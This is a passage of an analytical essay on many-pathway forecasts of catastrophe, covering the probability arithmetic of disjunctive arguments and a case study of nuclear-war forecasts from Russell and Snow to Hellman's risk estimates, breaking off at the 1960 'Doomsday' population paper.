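# Forecasts of disaster by any of several routes, and how they held up against events

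## What a many-pathway argument claims and how to test one

A many-pathway argument (also called a disjunctive argument) is an argument that an outcome is likely because any of several routes would bring it about. Forecasters of catastrophe have used it repeatedly since 1945. Some expected nuclear war to begin by accident, by escalation from a smaller war, or through the spread of the bomb to more states. In the 1960s and 1970s, writers who feared population growth predicted that famine, plague or war would end it. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of the world economy, reported that when one limit on growth was lifted, its simulated world ran into the next. Forecasts of financial collapse often take the same form, as do many recent arguments that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe.

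Much of what the older forecasters expected did not happen, or not on the scale and by the date they gave. Listing several routes to disaster may lead people to rate the danger higher than their evidence allows. Or these forecasters may simply have been wrong about wheat, oil and generals, and would have been just as wrong with a single route in mind.

A many-pathway argument claims that any one of several events is enough to bring about an outcome. For example, a traveller could miss a flight because the alarm doesn't go off, the train stops outside the station, the passport is in another coat, or the queue at security is an hour long. In a conjunctive argument, by contrast, every one of several steps must hold for the outcome to follow. A family hoping to be in a new house by June needs the seller to accept their offer, the bank to lend, the surveyor to find nothing alarming and the builders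 to finish on time. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of a June move is only about 66%.

The two forms are closer than they look, since catching the flight is itself conjunctive and requires avoiding every one of the mishaps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that both forms are simplifications, because a real disaster may follow if A and B hold together or if C holds alone. The form is also partly the forecaster's choice, since different people may describe the same danger in different forms. In the note's examples, both about AI, Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions at once, while Nate Soares treats it as the result of any one of several.

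### Adding up the routes

Suppose a forecaster lists six routes to some disaster, any of which would be sufficient, and gives each a 10% chance over the next thirty years. The chance that at least one route occurs could then be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how likely the routes are to occur together. The lower bound is the largest single probability, which applies if the six always occur together or not at all. The upper bound is the sum of the probabilities, which applies if no two can both occur.

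To get a single figure, people usually assume that the routes are independent, so that the occurrence of one leaves the chances of the others as they were. The forecaster can then multiply the chances of escaping each route and subtract the result from one:

P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If there are six routes to disaster and a 90% chance of escaping each, the chance of escaping all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. That leaves a 47% chance of disaster, even though each route is unlikely on its own. Engineers use the same arithmetic to estimate how often a machine with many parts will break down. The result is only as reliable as the six probabilities and the assumption that the routes are independent.

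### How the total goes wrong

Suppose that each of the six routes really has a 3% chance. The total is then 17%, so overestimating each route by seven points, which might go unnoticed in conversation, has raised the total by thirty. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, another post on the same forum, describes this as the reverse of a familiar way to make an event look unlikely, which is to divide it into many necessary steps and slightly underestimate the probability of each, so that the product is tiny. Slightly overestimating the probabilities of many sufficient routes makes the total very large, though no single figure looks unreasonable.

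The post's author adds that people seldom do this sum openly. They say the case for some outcome is disjunctive and leave the listener to work out the total, so the inflation never appears on paper. But this fault arises only when the individual probabilities are too high, as the author also says. If the 10% figures are right and the routes are independent, 47% is right too, and merely calling an argument disjunctive is no objection to it. Experiments can test whether people do inflate the individual probabilities, and psychologists have found that splitting a possibility into named cases before anyone judges it, which they call unpacking, often raises the total.

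A forecaster can also estimate each route's probability correctly and still get the total wrong by overlooking a premise that several routes share. The delayed train, the full car park and the long queue at security may all depend on its being the first day of the school holidays. If the premise behind the six routes has a 30% chance of holding, and each route has a 30% chance when it holds and none when it does not, then each route has an overall chance of 9%. When the premise holds, the chance of escaping all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the chance of disaster is 88%. Multiplying that by the premise's 30% gives an overall chance of 26%. A forecaster who treated the six 9% routes as independent would get 43%.

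The gap widens as the list grows. With twenty such routes, the calculation that assumes independence gives 85%, while the correct total stays just under 30% because it cannot exceed the probability of the premise. Past a certain length, adding routes makes the argument look better supported but barely raises the correct total, so the forecaster's effort would be better spent on the premise.

The remaining source of inflation is a vague endpoint. The disaster being forecast needs a definition precise enough to tell whether it has happened, and "collapse" and "catastrophe" have no such definition. A forecaster may estimate each route's chance of causing a severe crisis, then present the total as the chance that civilisation ends. Suppose each of six independent routes has a 10% chance of producing a severe crisis, and one such crisis in four ends civilisation. The chance of at least one severe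 crisis is 47%, but each route has only a 2.5% chance of ending civilisation, which gives a total of 14%.

Conversely, a total comes out too low when the forecaster leaves routes off the list. Six routes at 3% each make 17%, but if unlisted ones have a further 10% chance between them, the true figure is 25%. The usual remedy is to add an "any other way" entry, though its probability is hard to estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, mention fears that collisions in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth or worse. The technical report that followed dealt with three ways this might happen: a change in the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light, a black hole, and a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. Even a sound analysis of those three has little bearing on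 a fourth that no physicist has thought of.

The errors can make a many-pathway forecast too high or too low, so judging whether one is too high requires examining the pathways it lists, not just the form of the argument.

### Four questions for an old forecast

**Did any route occur at the forecast scale by the date?** It helps to judge the route and the endpoint separately. In a British parliamentary debate on disarmament in 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, predicted that air power more than any other force would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) quotes the speech at length. In the Second World War, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, but European civilisation survived. Baldwin was right about the route but wrong about the endpoint, which is a different mistake from predicting a route that never occurs.

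One way to test a many-pathway argument is to ask whether the routes shared a premise that failed. If all the routes failed for the same reason, the forecaster in effect had only one route, and the length of the list was misleading. If each failed for a different reason, then either the separate probabilities were too high or the world was lucky several times. The historical record seldom shows which of these two explanations is right.

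**Were probabilities stated, and how did the forecaster combine them?** Most forecasters of catastrophe have used words instead of numbers, which makes their forecasts hard to check. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success, and wrote that it had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it as something better. In one body of research the paper cites, the middle half of people's interpretations of the word "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

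For forecasters who do give numbers there is a standard measure, the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not, so that zero is perfect and lower is better. Take a forecaster who said that Bashar al-Assad had a 60% chance of still being president of Syria at the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of being out. He was still president, so the score is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32; had he fallen, it would have been 0.72. (Mellers and colleagues print 0.16 and 0.36 for this example, which is what one gets by counting only one of the two outcomes. Many people use that halved version for yes-or-no questions, and it ranks forecasters in the same order.)

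On the halved version of the score, a forecaster who gave the six-route disaster 47% scores 0.22 if it does not happen, and one who gave it 17% scores 0.03. If it does happen, they score 0.28 and 0.69. A single score, which is all that a forecast of the end of civilisation provides, is mostly luck. Over many questions, the average score becomes informative. So does calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% will happen. The team that Mellers and Tetlock describe won four years of forecasting tournaments run by the research arm of US intelligence, and its volunteers answered more than 500 questions.

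**What did the list miss?** If a disaster came by a route that nobody had named, the forecaster was right to be alarmed, even though the list was poor. Palladium's essay argues that fears of nuclear and industrial doom outlasted the original reasons for them because people were attached to the ending and found new ways to reach it. Nuclear winter replaced fallout, and global warming replaced pollution. A kinder reading is that scientists learned more. Either way, a forecast can never be shown wrong if the forecaster may add new routes whenever old ones fail, so it is only fair to judge it by the list as first published.

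### What a disaster that did not happen can prove

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance of happening by a certain date, another gives it 50%, and the date passes without a disaster. As the philosopher Thomas (2024) states in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, new evidence shifts probability towards hypotheses in proportion to how likely they make that evidence. The first forecaster gave a quiet outcome 95% and the second gave it 50%, so the evidence favours the first by 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. Someone who began undecided between them should end about 66% confident in the first. This shift is modest, even though most people would feel that the second forecaster had been humiliated.

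In the six-route example, the ratio for the two totals is even smaller, 83 to 53, or about 1.6 to 1. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore do little to distinguish a forecaster who put every route at more than three times its true probability from one who got every probability right.

Ten independent cases in which the predicted disaster did not happen, at 1.9 to 1 each, multiply to about 600 to 1. But the famous forecasts since 1945 are few and overlap in time, and some share premises about growth or human folly. A sceptic who multiplies their ratios as if they were independent makes the same mistake as a forecaster who ignores a shared premise. Forecasters who express certainty are easier to judge. Baldwin said of the destruction of European civilisation "as it will be". If we read that as a probability of only 99%, the survival of European civilisation favours someone who had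 said 5% over Baldwin by 95 to 1.

Another difficulty is that people remember the failed forecasts. Palladium's essay lists predictions of disaster from nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation, global warming and AI, notes that civilisation is still here, and suggests that the demand for technological apocalypses exceeds the supply. It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately, but takes their number as a sign of a common pattern.

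Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has criticised a cruder version of this argument, which concludes that AI is safe because one earlier scare came to nothing. A case picked because it failed shows only that at least one warning has failed, which everybody already knew. He compares it to hearing that Russia has good tanks from someone who searched a hundred aspects of war for a Russian strength and was bound to find one. To draw a general rule from false alarms, one would have to show that they are more common than dangers people underestimated, and Alexander lists examples of those too, including tobacco and leaded petrol. He doubts that anyone has made this comparison or could make it.

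Palladium's essay offers more than one case, so the crudest form of the objection doesn't apply, but the cases were still included because they failed. They therefore can't show how often such forecasts fail. They can still show whether the routes depended on one premise, whether the endpoint moved, and what the forecaster did with the numbers. Selection is a smaller problem for these details, but still a problem, because forecasts that came true may have had the same faults.

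Some warnings turn out wrong because people heed them. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) calls a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true a "suicidal prophecy", or, in plainer terms, a self-defeating forecast. The usual modern example is the warning about the ozone layer, which governments answered with a treaty. Merton is best known for the opposite case, which he illustrates with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. Unlike predictions about the orbit of Halley's comet, he remarks, predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe.

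Forecasts that prompt preventive action are hard to score. If a warning leads to action that removes four-fifths of the danger, the alarmed forecaster's 50% becomes 10% and the calm one's 5% becomes 1%. The probability of no disaster is then 90% on the alarmed view and 99% on the calm one, so a quiet outcome favours the calm forecaster only slightly. But any forecaster can claim that the warning averted the disaster, including one who warned of something that was never going to happen. Accepting that claim requires evidence that people acted because of the warning, that the action was large enough to matter, and that the change was not already under way. Merton's bank example suggests a further complication for financial forecasts, since predicting a collapse can help to cause it and the forecaster may then take credit for foresight.

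Extinction presents a stranger problem, because nobody is left to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom note that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors' records therefore understate the risk. In their simplest model, a catastrophe had a 50% chance of striking in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it if it struck. Among the histories in which humanity survives, only about 9% contain the catastrophe (0.05 out of 0.55). Survivors who took 9% as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Cold Button Issues' *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to prophets of doom, arguing that we can notice they were wrong only when we survive, so for all we know they are good at forecasting.

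A commenter on that post was not persuaded and offered an ordinary example. People each toss a biased coin hundreds of times, and whenever it lands heads, they may paint their blue tile red. Those who end with a blue tile will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. The commenter argued that each of them should still estimate the bias by counting heads in the usual way, because a blue tile is itself more likely when heads are rare. The post's author replied that people with red tiles are still around to see them, unlike the dead. The commenter accepted this difference but did not see why it should change the estimate.

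Thomas reaches the commenter's conclusion with more care. He agrees that, given survival, the true rate of potentially fatal events is probably higher than the rate in the record. But survival for so long is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel, so the record is a fair guide after all. To show that the observer's own life is beside the point, he imagines a Martian who was never in danger and who studies the Earth's history from outside. She should draw the same conclusion from the eruptions on record as a person on Earth. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, which takes survival of the Cold War as its example, argues that the two main schools of thought about such problems agree on this. (One school reasons as if each of us were a random draw from all the observers who exist, the other as if from all who might have existed.)

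Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, since evidence should be weighed by how likely each hypothesis made it, and survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. If he is right, extinction forecasts should be judged by the same rule as other forecasts, and the absence of a disaster still counts against the 50% forecaster by 1.9 to 1. The dispute hardly arises for most of the historical cases, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions, or a collapse of industrial output, would still leave many people alive to record it.

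None of this yet separates the effect of listing many routes from ordinary pessimism. Baldwin relied chiefly on one route, air power. The Victorian writers who expected industrial civilisation to end when the coal ran out also relied chiefly on one route, and they did no better. If people have been wrong about catastrophe whether they named six routes or one, the list may have contributed nothing to the error. The historical record can show that a particular forecaster ignored a shared premise or let an endpoint drift, but not what the same person would have said without the list. Testing that requires giving different lists to comparable people and asking them about the same danger.

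## Nuclear war by accident, escalation or spread, 1945 to today

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which meant that two hostile powers could attack each other with nuclear weapons. No country has exploded one in war since, though many able people expected it to happen. Some listed the ways a nuclear war would begin, while others argued from a single premise about how states behave, so their forecasts allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of argument.

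### What the forecasters wrote

In a 1950 essay, "The Future of Mankind", the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". A reader's review on LibraryThing's *Unpopular Essays* page lists them as the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, and a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. Russell wrote that the existing system "cannot possibly continue", but he did not claim to know which outcome was most likely.

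Russell's list gives three outcomes but does not describe several ways of reaching any of them, so it only looks like a many-pathway argument. All three outcomes rest on one premise, that sovereign states with nuclear weapons will sooner or later use them in war. Russell had held this view for years. *Has Man a Future?* (Russell, 1961) reprints his November 1945 speech to the House of Lords, in which he said that "either war stops or else the whole of civilized mankind stops". Parts of that speech were excellent forecasts. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) credits him with foreseeing cheaper and more destructive bombs, the fusion bomb, and a Soviet bomb within a few years, when the general who had run the American project did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1965.

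The premise also led Russell to reason that if a war between two nuclear powers was coming anyway, a short war while only one side had the bomb would be the lesser evil. In the late 1940s he repeatedly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Lackey regards this as effectively a call for preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, replies that Russell meant the threat to prevent a war. On either reading, Russell was wrong to expect a quick victory, because the United States had too few bombs, with nine in 1946 and at most fifty in 1948. His confidence was also dangerous, because almost any gamble looks attractive to someone who thinks disaster is certain.

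In later writings, Russell described how the war might start. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he compared the diplomacy of the day to "Chicken", a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Statesmen might play it safely a few times, he argued, but eventually neither side would back down, because neither could bear the other's derision. By 1961 he was also warning of false alarms. American radar operators had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers had set off before commanders recalled them. Russell wrote that a fatal mistake was improbable in any given month but "almost a certainty" over the years of cold war to come. He also expected a great many countries to acquire the bomb, until any two minor powers could drag the rest into war.

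C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, predicted a nuclear explosion within a shorter time. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1960: "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this certain if the arms race continued without an agreement on tests and other countries joined in. Snow mentioned accident, folly and madness as possible causes but thought it made no difference which it was, because enough weapons in enough hands were bound to produce an explosion.

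Others at the time reasoned the same way. A statement in *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament* (The Harvard Crimson, 1960) lists the dangers of limited wars that grow, preventive war, human and equipment failure, and the spread of the bomb to less stable countries, and concludes that "Dangers from repeated risks mount toward certainty." Two years later the Crimson printed remarks by Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, who argued that the hazard from irrational strategies or accident must rise with the number of players, and quoted Snow in support.

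In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. He did not say when the war would happen. His reason, as the lawyer Francis Boyle later published it, was that "The international system is simply too unstable to survive for long."

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) took a similar view of the state system but saw more chance of avoiding disaster. He counted some fifty thousand warheads, with the explosive force of 1.6 million Hiroshima bombs, and argued that nations were putting their sovereignty above human survival. Humanity would have to choose between extinction and disarmament, he wrote, and it was "hard to believe that it will not be soon", though he trusted people to disarm. He thought even a small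 risk of extinction was reason to act, because no one had the right to gamble with the species.

### Why a small yearly risk accumulates

Russell and Snow both relied on the fact that a small risk, repeated often enough, becomes a large one. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped to invent public-key cryptography, put this into mathematical form in 1985. *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* describes the world as always in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before the atomic bomb, the world could move from one to the other and back, as it did in 1914 and 1918, but he argues that we should now assume there is no way back from global war.

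The chance of entering the state of war in a given year, if it has not happened before, is the hazard rate. If that rate is p every year, then

P(war within n years) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches one as n grows, however small p is. This is the formula for combining independent routes, with years in place of routes. Hellman compares the situation to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has a 67% chance of being dead within six pulls of the trigger and a 97% chance within twenty. On the world's current path, he concluded, a third world war was "a mathematical certainty".

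He added that the conclusion holds even if the probability varies with time, which is not always true. Suppose the risk is 1% this year and halves every year afterwards. The chance that war ever comes is then only about 2%. If the risk instead falls by a twentieth each year, the chance is about 18%. War is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk does not shrink fast enough, and whether it shrinks depends on politics. Even if war were certain eventually, it could come in ten years or ten thousand, so Snow's forecast also needed an estimate of the yearly risk.

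### How Hellman estimates the rate

Engineers can estimate the rate of an event that has never happened by studying partial failures. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the method with the Concorde that crashed in July 2000. A tyre burst on debris, a piece of the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, but its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than one in ten of these failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who had studied the tyre failures and punctured tanks could have seen that the perfect safety record was misleading.

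In 2008 Hellman applied the same method to nuclear war by multiplying four quantities:

1. the yearly rate of events that could start a major crisis;
2. the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis;
3. the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon;
4. the chance that this use leads to full-scale nuclear war.

If, for example, three initiating events occur every fifty years (6% a year) and one in three leads to a major crisis, major crises occur at a rate of 2% a year. Hellman gave a range of 1% to 50% for the third quantity. If the fourth is 50%, the yearly risk of full-scale war is between 0.01% and 0.5%, a fifty-fold range that comes entirely from uncertainty about the third quantity.

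Hellman has since simplified the calculation. He merges the first two quantities into a single rate of major crises, because fewer estimates leave less room for error and bias, and he wants experts to give probability distributions instead of ranges. For now he estimates the annual risk of nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten. A risk of 10% a year seems too high, given 66 years of survival (he counts from 1955, when both sides had thousands of warheads). A risk of 0.1% seems too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. If major crises continued at the rate of one every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and Hellman doubts that the world would survive them all. That leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. A child born today who lives to 85 would face a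 25% chance of nuclear war at the bottom of that range and a 92% chance at the top.

The weak point in the estimate is the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear war. If crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis happen once every 66 years and are the only route to nuclear war, a yearly risk of 1% would mean that two in three of them end in nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, which would give a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who sat in the same meetings, put the risk at one in a hundred, which gives about 0.015% a year, well below Hellman's lower limit. The two men may have been estimating different things, since Kennedy spoke of war and Bundy of a nuclear exchange, and a war need not have become nuclear.

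Hellman would also count lesser crises, so his 1% figure need not come only from crises as serious as the Cuban one. But it is still a judgement about 1962 extended over time. In his chapter he also uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, though he concedes that a war might stay limited.

### Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents

Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett give a much fuller list in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018). Their model has fourteen linked scenarios. A state may launch a deliberate first strike or fire because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Nuclear war may follow a crisis or conventional war, through deliberate or inadvertent escalation, or a nuclear explosion outside war, such as a terrorist's bomb. They also collected sixty historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they did not calculate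 a total probability.

Hellman extrapolates from one famous crisis, so he could easily miss a danger that took another form. Using fourteen scenarios makes that less likely and shows where different routes pass through the same step, but small overestimates add up across the list. An analyst who entered 0.2% a year for each scenario when the true chance was 0.05% would raise the total from 0.7% to 2.8%. Most of the scenarios have never happened in full, so analysts have little evidence for correcting such an error except the incidents and the years without a war.

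### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

If the chance of nuclear war each year is a constant p, the chance of getting through the 77 years from the first Soviet test to 2026 without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷.

| Yearly rate | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Starting in 1955, as Hellman does, would leave 71 years and change little. At 1% the chance of no war would be 49%.

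A rate of 10% is therefore almost ruled out, and at any rate above about 4% the chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would have been less than one in twenty. The evidence is weak for distinguishing between lower rates, and favours 0.1% over 1% by only 2 to 1. Someone who began in 1949 with equal confidence in the four rates in the table would now put 62% on the lowest, 31% on 1%, 6% on 3% and almost nothing on 10%. Their estimate of the risk for the coming year would have fallen from 3.5% to about 0.6%, which would still be unacceptably high for a power station.

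Snow's forecast failed badly. If his "certainty" means 99% within ten years, it implies a rate of about 37% a year. He predicted only that bombs would go off, which could happen without a war, but none has gone off by accident either. Read the same way, Russell's 1950 forecast implies a chance of about 9% a year that one of his three outcomes would occur, and none had by 2000. Morgenthau and Schell are harder to judge because "for long" and "soon" have no date. At 3% a year from 1979, the world would still have had a 24% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, so Morgenthau was wrong if he meant near-certainty within a generation, but not necessarily if he meant a rate like that.

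Hellman's estimate of 1% a year is easily consistent with the record, but so is 0.1%. All these figures are also averages, which can hide changes in the risk over time. Suppose the annual rate was 2% until the end of 1991 and has been 0.3% since. The chance of no war over the whole period would be about 39%, almost the same as at a constant 1.2%, but the present risk would be only a quarter as high.

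### Were the near misses luck?

The worst day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but others talked him out of it. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace over the Arctic, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. A Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy did not order the attack.

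Washington also did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. Most of Kennedy's advisers, and at first Kennedy himself, had favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, later said that the Soviet forces would almost certainly have used nuclear weapons against the invaders.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. UnHerd (2021) lists Petrov's decision as the most disturbing of several reasons why Russell's prediction failed, since it would mean that Russell was almost right.

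People who see luck in these episodes point out that the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty and on facts the decision-makers did not have. Others see safeguards at work, and regard catching a false alarm as a normal event in a system designed to do so. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, and he judged correctly. Had he been wrong, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. The bombers that alarmed Russell were under orders to turn back at a set point unless told to continue.

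Counting incidents adds little to what the years without nuclear war already show about the yearly risk. If each of the sixty incidents that Baum and his colleagues collected had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was under 5%. At 1% each, it was 55%. So the typical incident was probably not very dangerous. But sixty incidents in about seven decades is a little under one a year, and a ceiling of 5% on each puts the yearly rate below roughly 4%, about the same limit as the years without war give on their own. Incidents have been frequent but have seldom gone far, and these facts offset each other in the yearly risk.

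To learn more, one has to judge how close a particular incident came to nuclear war, and such judgements are uncertain. Hellman puts the chance that the submarine would have used its torpedo at around 25%, partly because one of the two officers involved had wanted to. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared a clash with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed, since one of the two generals was willing. Both estimates rest on very little data, and hindsight may distort them as well. Psychologists have used the Cuban crisis in an experiment on how experts reconsider what might have happened.

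The details suggest that accident and escalation are not independent routes to nuclear war. The submarine, the stray U-2, the nuclear-armed fighters and the plans for invasion were all dangerous in the same fortnight and for the same reason. An officer who sees a strange signal in calm times has good grounds to think it an error, but in a crisis he is half expecting an attack. Petrov's judgement in 1983 looks better because that year was tense.

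Treating the routes to war as independent hardly changes the estimated yearly risk. If four routes each have a 10% chance of leading to war during a major crisis, and none otherwise, one crisis in 66 years gives a risk of 0.52% a year, against 0.60% if the routes are assumed to be independent. The link between them matters more for prevention, because avoiding the crisis removes all four dangers at once. Both readings seem partly right on this evidence. The checks on false alarms worked well in ordinary times, but in October 1962 much depended on the restraint of a few people who did not know how much danger they were in.

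### From the test ban to 2026

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. By the end of the 1960s each superpower could retaliate after any first strike, largely because it had missiles on submarines, so neither had much to gain from striking first. Lackey thinks the greatest weakness of Russell's 1959 book is that Russell did not analyse this kind of deterrence, even though the first missile submarines were already being built when the book came out.

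The bomb also spread more slowly than people feared. In 1963 Kennedy said there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is part of the reason, and so is cost. UnHerd points out that a country that wants a deterrent needs a whole arsenal and the means to launch it, and most have not found that worth the trouble.

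It is harder to say whether the forecasts failed because people acted on them. Snow's forecast assumed that there would be no agreement on tests and that the arms race would continue. Governments reached a partial test agreement within three years, so he could claim that they had heeded him, but the arms race went on and the world's stockpile grew until 1986. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably did more than any speech to bring about the hotline and the test ban. The political scientist John Mueller, who has also compared nuclear alarm with alarm about AI, argues that the great powers had little desire for another world war regardless.

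*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes the judgement that, since the end of the Cold War, the chance of tens of thousands of bombs devastating civilisation had become far smaller, while the risk of a few going off in a local conflict was growing. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But India and Pakistan have about 300 between them and have fought repeatedly, most recently in May 2025. Hellman cites studies in which smoke from a nuclear war between the two countries harms crops worldwide and kills up to a billion people. He adds that such a war would raise the risk of one involving the United States and Russia or China.

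Relations between the largest nuclear powers have also worsened. Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of danger, at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, compared with seventeen minutes after the Cold War. The setting reflects the *Bulletin*'s alarm but is not a probability, so nobody can score its accuracy as a forecast.

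Numerical forecasts are lower than one might expect from the clock. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave about a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 1%. Over 21 years, those figures come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. These are about a quarter and a twentieth of Hellman's estimate, though for a more precisely defined disaster.

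An Atlantic Council survey from early 2025 sounds far more alarming, because nearly half of its respondents expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. That figure is a share of people, not a probability. Half the respondents could have put the chance slightly above even and the rest slightly below, or half could have been certain and the rest dismissed the idea. The question also covered any use, including a single small weapon on a battlefield. The 77 years do not contradict even the gloomiest of these answers, since conditions may have changed, but they do mean that anyone who now expects nuclear war within a few years needs to explain why.

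### The four questions

Several of the routes occurred in part, but none at the forecast scale by the forecast date. China tested a bomb in 1964, within the six years Snow had allowed, and false alarms and crises occurred, as Russell had predicted. None of these events had led to a nuclear explosion in war or by accident by 1970 or 2000, and none has since.

The most likely reason that most of these routes did not end in war is that leaders on both sides expected retaliation, so when an alarm sounded or a crisis worsened, they looked for a reason not to fire. If that is right, the accident and escalation forecasts shared an assumption that a mistake would usually lead to war, and listing many routes strengthened the case for disaster less than it seemed to. The record since 1949 does not disprove the premise about the state system. Sovereign states have lived with nuclear weapons for longer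 than Russell thought possible, but that does not show they can do so for ever.

None of the four forecasters stated a probability below certainty or gave a yearly rate. When Russell and Snow added up dangers, they added them over time more than across routes. Morgenthau named no routes and was as sure as Snow, so listing routes does not separate the overconfident from the rest in this group. The forecasters were right that a repeated risk accumulates, but they assumed without any estimate that it would accumulate quickly, and this simpler fault probably accounts for much of the error.

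The lists omitted nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which scientists first described in detail in 1983. Most of the other things they omitted made war less likely, including the submarines, the many countries that could have built a bomb but did not, and the peaceful end of the Soviet Union. Russell did allow for events he could not list, writing "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". This exception was the part of his forecast that came true, though he gave it no probability.

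## Famine, plague and war in the population forecasts of 1960 to 1975

The world's population reached three billion around 1960, only about thirty years after it reached two billion. Better medicine and sanitation had cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high. Over the next fifteen years, many writers forecast that this growth would end in catastrophe. The most precise forecast involved one route to disaster and the most famous involved three. Both were wrong, so comparing them helps to show whether the extra routes made any difference.

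### An equation that reached infinity

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper that gave a date for the end of the world. Its lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was a physicist in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the standard equation for a growing population, in which the yearly increase is the population N multiplied by a growth rate a:

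dN/dt = aN

If a stays constant, the population doubles at regular intervals. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as the flies multiply, because they compete for the same food, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that human beings are different because they can communicate. More people make a stronger coalition against nature, so the growth rate rises with the population. If it rises in proportion, the solution is

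N = K / (t₀ − t)

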